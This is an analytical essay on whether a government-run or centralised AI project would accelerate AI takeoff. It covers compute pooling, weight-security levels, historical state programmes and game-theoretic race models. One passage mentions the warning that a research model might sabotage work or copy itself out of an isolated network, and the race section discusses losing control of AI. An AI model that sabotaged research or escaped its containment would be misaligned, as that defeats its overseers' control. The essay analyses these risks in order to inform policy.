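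A government could get power to an AI project faster. Berg and Ho note that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. They estimate that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use priority orders to direct that capacity to the project. Or it could requisition power from existing plants near large data-centre sites at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania. Berg and Ho calculate that this would take about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania.

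However, the estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the full cost of an AI campus, including chips, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. At that price, three years of spending at $244 billion a year would pay for about 18 gigawatts. The gas plants planned for 2027 would cover only half of that, and requisitioning the rest would take power from many more homes and factories. A government might manage this in a war, but a president would find it much harder in peacetime, with the public already angry about data centres.

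Permits are easier to change. A July 2025 order speeds up federal permits for data centres, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. States, counties and electricity companies make many of the other decisions, and Congress could override some of them. Quicker permits would also help private developers build faster, so a state could speed up AI progress this way without a government project, while remaining little more than a customer.

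### Pooled compute

Pooling developers' chips is the only way to give a project much more compute at once without making more chips. Each frontier developer today can use only the chips it owns or rents, and competition law and self-interest would make it difficult to borrow a rival's chips for one enormous training run. A government could order developers to pool their chips or pay them to do it.

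Suppose three developers have equal amounts of compute and combine them, so that the merged project can carry out a training run three times as large. Suppose also that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. Without the merger, one developer would reach the same size after t years, where 5^t = 3. The time saved is therefore:

t = ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 1.10 / 1.61 ≈ 0.68 years

The merger would save about eight months. It would save more if compute were growing slowly, because each developer alone would then need longer to triple its compute.

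| Growth of the largest training runs | Time that tripling compute saves |
|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 0.68 years |
| 2.5 times a year, the growth rate of AI chip sales | 1.2 years |
| 1.3 times a year, if spending stopped growing and only chips improved | 4.2 years |

Berg and Ho expect consolidating the whole American industry to have a larger effect. They estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which they equate to about a year of progress.

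These figures assume that the merged project can use all the chips together, but Google's chips run different software from Nvidia's, and the data centres are hundreds of miles apart. A more serious difficulty is that developers use many of the chips to answer customers' requests, and customers' payments help finance the next data centre. A project that took every chip for training would lose that income, and the government would have to replace it. If the project left alone the chips that serve customers, the training run would be less than three times as large.

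### Shared algorithms and secret data

Developers keep their best training methods secret from one another, so a merger would also let them share what they know. Suppose one company has found a way to halve the compute that a given model needs, and another has found a different way to do the same. If the methods work together, the merged project needs only a quarter of the original compute, half of what either company needed before. If both companies have found the same method, they gain nothing by sharing it.

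Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' knowledge overlaps. Researchers often move between companies and take ideas with them, and the companies' models perform similarly, which both suggest a good deal of overlap. The gain from pooling ideas would come only once, at the merger, though afterwards the researchers would no longer repeat one another's experiments. But three competing teams may try a wider range of ideas than one team that has to agree on a plan.

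Governments hold data that no company can get, such as intelligence reports, satellite images, intercepted messages and results from weapons laboratories. Most secret archives are small by the standards of AI training, so they would add little to the finite supply of public text. Epoch AI estimated that the searchable web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text. Ten million secret reports of 5,000 words each would add 0.01% to that.

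Intercepted communications could be a much larger source of data, but they would consist mostly of ordinary conversation, and using them would raise serious legal problems. Secret data is valuable because of what it covers. Records of nuclear tests could improve a model for weapons design, and labelled satellite images could help a model find missile launchers. Little of this would make a model better at AI research, the skill that matters most for takeoff. The records that AI companies keep of their own experiments, including failed ones, would probably help more.

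### A jump compared with faster growth

Most of these measures give AI progress a one-time boost. After three developers merge, they have three times the compute that one developer would have had, but that compute then grows at the same rate as before. The merged project stays eight months ahead of the old schedule and gets no further ahead unless something else changes. A priority order also helps only once, because a project at the front of the queue cannot move up again.

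The gain from a lasting rise in the growth rate starts small and accumulates. If a government raised growth in the supply of AI chips from 2.5 to 3 times a year, the country would have 20% more new computing power after one year than it would otherwise have had. The gain would take six years to reach the factor of three that the merged project gets on its first day. Faster growth is therefore worth more than the merger only if takeoff is more than six years away.

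Chip production also limits how large training runs can get. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while chip production grows 2.5 times, the largest run's share of all AI chips doubles each year. At that rate, the largest run would go from using 5% of the chips to needing all of them in a little over four years. A government project could reach that limit sooner if the government took chips from other users. To raise the limit, the government would have to expand the supply of factories, memory and electricity faster than companies that are already spending a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project did.

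### From more compute to faster research

Tripling compute makes research less than three times as fast, because the extra compute goes to less promising experiments and some steps take the same time however many chips are available. If, for illustration, research speed rises with the square root of compute, tripling compute makes research 1.73 times as fast, and the merged project would do a year of research in about seven months. The extra $260 billion a year in public money, which raises investment by 45%, would make research only about 1.2 times as fast, even if compute also rose by 45%.

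The country may gain less from a merger than the project does. If the three original teams were all making the same discoveries, replacing them with one team working at 1.73 times the speed of each is a clear improvement. If they were exploring different ideas, the country could lose some of those ideas while its leading project moved faster. A merger therefore helps a government more if it wants to reach one capability first than if it wants broad progress.

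A jump in compute would matter much more if it got a project past the point where AI does nearly all the research. Before that point, human researchers and purchases of new chips set the pace, so the jump produces a burst of progress and then growth returns to its old rate. After it, progress keeps accelerating as long as r is above 1. Extra compute could get a project to that point by allowing a larger training run, or by running more AI researchers once they are good enough.

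Suppose AI can take over the research once a developer completes a training run of a certain size. If private developers would have completed that run anyway, the merger brings the whole takeoff forward by about eight months. Rivals who stay on the old schedule start eight months later, and that delay would leave them much further behind than it does today. On the accelerating path with r at 1.4, the merged project's software would be more than 60 times as good as theirs 17 months after the project's takeoff began.

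If private investment dried up just short of that point, the jump would save more than eight months. With spending flat and chips improving by only 30% a year, a single developer would need more than four years to triple its compute. A government that merged three developers could do it in the time it took to connect their data centres. A state project could therefore change the date of takeoff most during a crash in AI investment, which is probably also when the government could buy the chips most cheaply.

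## Could secrecy and bureaucracy make it slower?

State control would probably slow a frontier developer's research, and strict security could cancel the speed gained by pooling compute. In the earlier example, merging three developers made research 1.73 times as fast. Rules that slowed the researchers by 42% would cancel that gain. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the strictest security slows research, so the evidence comes from expert opinion, a draft security standard and the history of other state programmes.

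### Where the delays would come from

The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, but frontier developers recruit worldwide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes an unnamed senior researcher at a leading American developer who said that well over half of frontier researchers are foreign-born. Some of them will have become citizens, so a clearance rule would exclude fewer than the figure suggests. If a project lost a third of its researchers and progress were proportional to research labour (λ = 1), it would progress a third more slowly. If λ were 0.7, it would progress about a quarter more slowly. National laboratories can already give foreign staff limited access to secret material, and Harris and Harris want the government to expand that scheme.

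Secret projects also divide their staff into compartments, groups that are each allowed to know about only one piece of work. If one team learns that a training method fails, a team in another compartment may spend a month learning the same thing. Compartments would also reduce the benefit of merging the developers, because the project could combine their secret training methods only if someone were allowed to know them all.

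Approvals would delay individual experiments. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, predicts that staff under strict security would wait for permission to run experiments, use certain tools or unlock a workspace after a false alarm. If an experiment takes two days and approval takes one, a researcher who must see each result before planning the next experiment would complete two-thirds as many. A researcher with several projects would lose less time, because they could work on one while waiting for approval on another.

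The same wait would slow research far more once AI systems did the work. If AI could finish the experiment in an hour, a one-day wait before each run would cut the number of experiments it could do one after another by 96%. Officials could approve whole research programmes in advance, or let other AI systems do the checking, but either would weaken their control.

The essay also predicts that security would slow safety research more than other research. Much safety work consists of testing the newest models in many ways, and fewer people could do that under strict security.

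Government purchasing can take longer than several generations of AI models. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022. If software doubled every 4.5 months, it would double almost twelve times in those 53 months. JEDI was an unusually bad case, and agencies have faster kinds of contract.

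Some staff would resign rather than do military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The resignations hardly affected Google's research, but a military project could not settle such a protest by giving up military work. Fewer people may object in wartime. Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, is the only scientist known to have quit it for reasons of conscience. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best AI researchers would accept remote sites and surveillance because they see their work as a calling, but they offer no survey to support this.

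A centralised project would also end competition between the developers it absorbed. Today a company that backs a bad idea soon sees a rival's model overtake its own. A single national project would have only foreign rivals to reveal such a mistake, and they might be working in secret too.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion about AI security uses a scale of five levels of protection against theft, defined by the research organisation RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security specialists and staff of frontier developers.

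| Level | Attacks that the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates or disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop top-priority operations by leading states. The experts disagreed about the upper levels: some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

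*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest security level into a draft list of requirements, with advice from security staff at developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. They are meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer's research network would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights would stay in enclaves, each housed in a single building and running only code that the developer had tested and signed. Two people would have to authorise critical operations on the weights. Buildings would need shielding, because computers give off signals that spies can pick up from outside.

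Hardware would also limit how quickly data could leave an enclave. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the connection carries 1 megabit a second, a thief would need about six months to copy it. But the limit would hamper researchers too. Training one model in several data centres requires the sites to exchange a lot of data, and anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this might make such training infeasible, and they have not found a solution. A government that merged three developers might therefore have to choose between SL5 and a training run that used all the developers' data centres.

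Research ideas are harder to protect than weights, because an employee can reveal an idea in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five levels to training methods and other know-how. At the highest level, staff would do sensitive work only at approved sites, accept limits on travel and perhaps live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

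Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the lowest two security levels to cause little disruption and the third to cause a noticeable amount. The fourth and fifth would change how the whole organisation worked. They give no figure for how much research would slow. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and had significant drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed them. Only one of the 20 workshop participants specialised in AI research, so the study is better evidence about how spies work than about how much longer experiments would take.

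Time is a bigger obstacle to securing AI data centres than money. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, a small fraction of what the largest technology companies already spend each year. But no existing site can make full use of frontier AI while protecting it from the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues aim to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

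Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, argues that preparing this option would not itself slow research. A government could help build the sites now and impose the strictest rules only when models became dangerous enough. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to make that switch within six months. If research ran at half speed during those months, a merged project would lose three of the eight months it had gained by pooling compute.

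Some of these burdens would ease as AI took over the research. AI systems could do their work inside the isolated network, since they don't go home or attend conferences. But Thiergart and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. A developer that took this danger seriously would have to restrict the AI systems doing its research as well.

### The case for government security

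Harris and Harris think that the present lack of security is worse than the delay that secrecy and bureaucracy could cause. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company spent months without fixing two flaws that together would have let someone access and copy its most valuable weights. Current and former researchers generally believed that a single insight, explained in ten minutes, could let a rival train frontier models ten times as efficiently.

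They also argue that companies cannot solve the problem alone. A developer that slows down to improve security may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo agrees, and adds that a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its models. Companies also lack regular access to secret intelligence about the spies who target them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private employers can ever vet staff well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

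The claim that spies have penetrated every developer rests largely on unnamed interviewees, and outsiders cannot check it. The argument about incentives is stronger because it doesn't depend on their testimony. But it supports making the government a security partner more than putting it in charge of a centralised project. Government agencies also fail to keep secrets. In 2015 US officials discovered that hackers they suspected of working for China had stolen security-clearance records on more than 21 million people.

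Harris and Harris accept that intensive vetting, monitoring of communications and inspections of personal phones "slow down research and frustrate researchers". In their view, falling behind China because of excessive security would be as bad as falling behind because of theft. They therefore want the government to support tools that make secure research more convenient.

Both sides expect security to slow research. Harris and Harris care more about the gap between the United States and China. Theft helps the thief without slowing the victim, but sabotage could slow the victim directly. If a rival could secretly corrupt training runs, security that prevented this might save more time than it took.

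### Four earlier state programmes

Two of the best-known state technology programmes succeeded quickly, and two that aimed at intelligent computers fell far short of their goals.

| Programme | Dates | Cost at the time | Openness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | 1942–1945 | About $2 billion | Secret | First atomic bomb test in July 1945 |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1994 | Just under 57 billion yen | Largely open | Working parallel computers, but almost no commercial use |
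| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Largely open | Advances in parallel computing, but no broad machine intelligence |
| Operation Warp Speed (United States) | 2020–2021 | About $18 billion by late 2020 | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020 |

The US Army took over the atomic bomb programme in 1942 and exploded a bomb about three years later. The project was fast partly because its leaders made exceptions to their own security rules. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss their work with one another. Groves also overruled security officers who did not want to clear Oppenheimer. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen, and the United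 States was at war with Italy, when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described how secrecy had slowed a team doing calculations at Los Alamos. The team solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months. They also reorganised their work, so secrecy cannot explain the whole ninefold difference.

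The Manhattan Project accepted the burdens of strict secrecy but still failed to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union, the adversary that mattered most. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, each passed information about the design to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Soviet spies might have learned even more from an open project.

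Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason. The country's main computer companies lent researchers to a shared institute, which focused on logic programming, a method that treats computing as drawing conclusions from stated facts and rules. The institute built the machines, but ordinary commercial processors improved so quickly that specialised ones lost most of their advantage. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, but few people wanted it.

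Partly in response to Japan, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. It planned a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. By the late 1980s the vehicle could follow roads slowly, but computer vision and reasoning had not advanced as far as the plan required. DARPA cut much of the AI funding and moved money towards faster computers.

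Both projects published much of their research, so secrecy was not why they failed. It is also unclear whether companies would have done better. Many private firms that sold specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s too, because the approach did not work well enough.

Military involvement did not prevent Operation Warp Speed from moving quickly. An Army general managed the logistics, and officials used a kind of contract that avoids many normal purchasing rules. The government mostly bought results from competing companies. It supported six COVID-19 vaccines of three different types and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, so doses would be ready if a vaccine worked. Pfizer took no development money but received a $1.95 billion order that depended on success. Sanofi and GSK's vaccine fell behind in December 2020 after a weak immune response in older adults, but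 by then two others were ready.

### What the successes had in common

Both successful programmes had a clear goal. A test could show whether a bomb exploded, and trials could show whether a vaccine prevented disease. But DARPA also set measurable goals for its vehicle, so a clear goal was not enough to ensure success.

The state of the science probably mattered more. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Fermi's reactor produced a controlled chain reaction early in the project. By 2020 scientists knew which part of the coronavirus a vaccine should target, although no regulator had yet fully approved an mRNA vaccine. The two computing projects, by contrast, depended on discoveries that nobody knew how to make.

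Having the government as a customer helped in some cases. It wanted the bombs and ordered the vaccines, so the developers did not have to find a market, whereas Japan's project needed companies to choose its machines over cheaper ones. DARPA also had an intended customer, the armed forces, but that could not make up for immature science.

Both successful projects also funded several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project developed three ways to enrich uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. When one design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, Los Alamos turned to another. The Fifth Generation project had far fewer alternatives when logic programming disappointed.

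Four cases cannot show how much each of these factors contributed, because the programmes also differed in almost everything else, including budget, urgency and technology. The sample is also biased, because people remember the bomb and the vaccines for having worked, while the public may never hear of a secret programme that failed. The cases do refute two simple rules, that secrecy always prevents speed and that a determined government can buy any technology, but they give no basis for estimating whether a centralised AI project would lose 10% or 50% of its speed.

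### How well AI fits the pattern

AI meets some of the conditions that the successful programmes shared. A government could set a more specific goal than "build AGI", such as automating AI research. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes that officials define and test for an AI that could do ten years of AI research in one. Private developers would build it while the government coordinated computing power and security. Laye is certain that this would take only a year, but gives no calculation. He also reports that forecasters and policy experts at a workshop doubted that direct government management was feasible, but saw a clear need for government help against spies.

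Frontier AI developers mostly lack a single customer, since they earn money from millions of users. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that AGI would be valuable in countless fields, unlike a bomb, which has one purpose. They expect an attempt to restrict the knowledge to fail and to stifle American progress, and they want public money to support alternatives to today's main technical approach. The lack of a single customer would matter less during an intelligence explosion. Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to become more valuable for a developer's own research than for sale, which would make the developer its own most important customer.

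The science is somewhere between that of 1942 and that of 1982. Larger training runs have produced better models for years, so a state project would have a proven method to scale up. But nobody has shown that the same methods lead to superintelligence, or that r stays above 1 once humans no longer take part in the research. The science would be firmer if a private developer first showed that AI could do nearly all of its research. A government that took over then would be closer to the Army's position in 1942. But it would also be taking over just as experiments began to take hours instead of days, when each day's wait for an official's approval would set research back the most.

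## Would one state's project start or speed up a race?

A centralised or openly military AI project in the United States would probably push China towards one of its own, even if neither government wanted a race. Both would then have reasons to hurry that have little to do with their budgets, such as the fear that a month spent on testing would give the other the lead. The strength of a rival's reaction would depend on whether its leaders believed superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, and on how much they feared losing control of it.

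### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel threatened. The second state responds, its response seems to confirm the first state's fears, and both end up less safe. Suppose the United States merged three frontier developers and moved their staff to guarded sites, only to keep out Chinese spies. Chinese officials might think the United States was pursuing a breakthrough to use against them. If they then merged China's developers, American officials would take it as proof that their own merger had been necessary.

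AI makes it particularly hard for governments to judge each other's intentions. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, and that tests of AI models are often imprecise. Two governments could disagree about which of them was ahead even if they had the same evidence. A private company that trains a larger model has an obvious commercial motive, but a defence ministry doing the same would struggle to convince anyone that its purpose was peaceful.

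Secrecy can draw attention to a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Soviet spies sent similar warnings, and by early 1943 the Soviet Union had a small bomb programme.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

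A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is small, the teams are close together and a little less caution can decide the race.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. The cost is ε/2, because the team causes the extra risk only when it wins. The teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost are equal:

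s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n) = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5

The race therefore ends in disaster half the time. If both teams had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, and each team's expected payoff would have been 0.5 instead of 0.25. But neither team would stay at complete safety, because a team that cut safety slightly would gain twice as much as it lost.

The model's formulas for other cases give these chances of disaster, all with µ = 1:

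| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity generally raise the risk of disaster. The most surprising result is that knowing about capabilities raises it too. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. More teams can lower the risk, but only where capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

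A state project could reduce the number of teams and increase the enmity between them. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1. If all teams knew one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster would stay at about 67%, so the extra enmity would cancel the benefit of having fewer teams.

Nobody has measured µ or e for real projects, and real teams can change their precautions as they go, so these percentages are not forecasts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a later model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase risk, because developers respond by deploying immature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous in that model.

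### The Manhattan Trap

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the teams race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that make a state want to race for superintelligence should also make it want to avoid the race.

Their first premise is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires the superintelligence to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and to be able to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second premise is that states understand this advantage and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either premise, but adopt both because a government that rejected them would have little reason to race.

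If both premises are true, though, the rival also sees the project as a threat to its survival. It can try to steal the technology to shrink the leader's advantage, or attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres and amounts of electricity, which would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

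A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, and the rapid improvement needed for a decisive advantage would leave less time to work out how to control the system. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

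Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9 (about 11%). They therefore think that even unreliable ways of checking on a rival could be enough to make holding back the better choice.

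That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. Elsewhere they imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally bad. This United States would race, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would too. The required confidence is much higher because racing carries only a 10% chance of disaster, whereas under the payoffs of 10 and 2, even an unopposed race is a terrible outcome.

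The argument also applies only to states that believe in a decisive advantage. A government could speed up AI for economic growth or ordinary military gains without accepting either premise, and a rival might still conclude that the government was racing for superintelligence.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much two states must fear losing control of AI before pausing serves their own interests. Each state either pauses or races, and the model assumes that pausing is completely safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins.

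The result depends on four numbers. C is the harm from losing control, measured against a gain of 1 for winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is one half if the states are equally capable.

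A state that expects its rival to pause should also pause if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

where s is 0.85 and B = (1 − s)/σ. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A second formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races, which is about 8.9 in the same case. Roussel and colleagues use such thresholds to describe four strategic worlds.

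| World | What the states do | Cost of losing control, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6, for equal states |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9, for equal states |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9, for equal states |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | 1.4 to 3.6, if the lead is 0.2 |

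Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less or the outcome is less predictable. If W falls to 0.7, the Trust world begins at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. If σ doubles to 0.2, it also begins at 0.8, and both states pause regardless once the cost passes 2.2.

The Subversion world matters most for a state that hopes to pause after building a lead. A merger that gave the United States a larger lead would make American leaders more willing to pause, but it could also make China more tempted to exploit a pause. If the lead were 0.2, China would join the pause only if its leaders rated the harm from losing control above 3.6.

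In the model, leaders act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this cost is rising, citing open letters by scientists, the 2023 Bletchley summit, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and public concern does not always change policy, as Trump's opposition to federal regulation shows. The model also leaves out elections, third countries and the possibility that a state slows down without stopping. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

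### The case against holding back

Supporters of racing think the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both do worse if they race than if neither does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with different payoffs. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Supporters of racing and Katzke and Futerman disagree mostly about whether a state would be better off racing alone than if nobody raced.

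Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, it brings a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing add that slower AI development would delay medical and economic benefits. They also say it might do little for safety, because researchers need advanced models to study and could use them as assistants.

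The Trump administration shares the concern about falling behind. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Trump gave the Force the aim of keeping America ahead in "Super Intelligence", his term for AI in general. A foreign official could easily read these statements as a commitment to build superintelligence, though neither makes one. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has similarly argued that a moratorium observed only by the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report.

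This worry has some historical support. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had really stopped. The treaty had no inspection system, so the case is evidence against unverified restraint more than against restraint in general.

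Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious case for racing in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety. Armstrong's model supports this argument in one respect. When all teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.6.

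Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan needs too much to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American safety rules or lose a war in which American losses were bearable. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety work, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The lead might also not last. Hatz reports that Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, expects AI secrets to leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos, leaving the leader little time for safety work.

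They identify three risks in a race: the United States could lose, the race could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They consider the third risk new in the history of arms races, because a bomb cannot pursue its own goals. A race would increase this risk by taking time and money from safety research and making cooperation on safety harder, and the least cautious competitor could then decide the outcome for everyone.

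If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing, the fourth assumption could come true because Americans acted on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that a state can influence whether its rival races. These opinions are not independent, because both researchers co-wrote the paper with Rendall, and Dung also worked on the moratorium model.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began largely as a race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was making little effort to build one. The discoverers of nuclear fission worked in Berlin, and Germany started a uranium research programme in 1939. In August of that year Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Many scientists who had fled the Nazis joined the Allied project because they feared that Hitler would get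 one first.

In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues told Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. Speer decided that it could not affect the war and approved only modest research. Two months later the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. The Allies did not find clear proof that Germany was far from building a bomb until November 1944, when an American intelligence team captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the project had its factories, and it continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

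The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, and wrongly dismissing it could have been catastrophic. Although the fear proved mistaken, it probably brought nuclear weapons forward by years, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify such an expensive gamble. It also helped start a real race with the Soviet Union. After the United States used two bombs on Japan in August 1945, Stalin made his small programme a national priority.

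American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. Intelligence analysts warned that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, analysts estimated that the Soviets had only four operational missiles, about a tenth of the American number. In both cases, better intelligence about the rival would have been worth far more than it cost.

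### How racing changes the pace

A race can bring takeoff forward without giving either side a larger lead. Suppose the United States merges its developers and brings its takeoff forward by eight months, as in the earlier example, and China responds with a merger that saves it as much time. The gap between them stays the same, but both countries have eight fewer months to prepare. China might gain less from a merger because it has fewer advanced chips, but it could make up some of the difference by stealing American methods, in which case American research spending would speed up both projects.

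Racing also shortens the time between generations of AI. If a developer spends six months building each model and three months testing it before using it for further research, a generation takes nine months. If both sides cut testing to one month, a generation takes seven months, so both progress 29% faster with the same number of chips.

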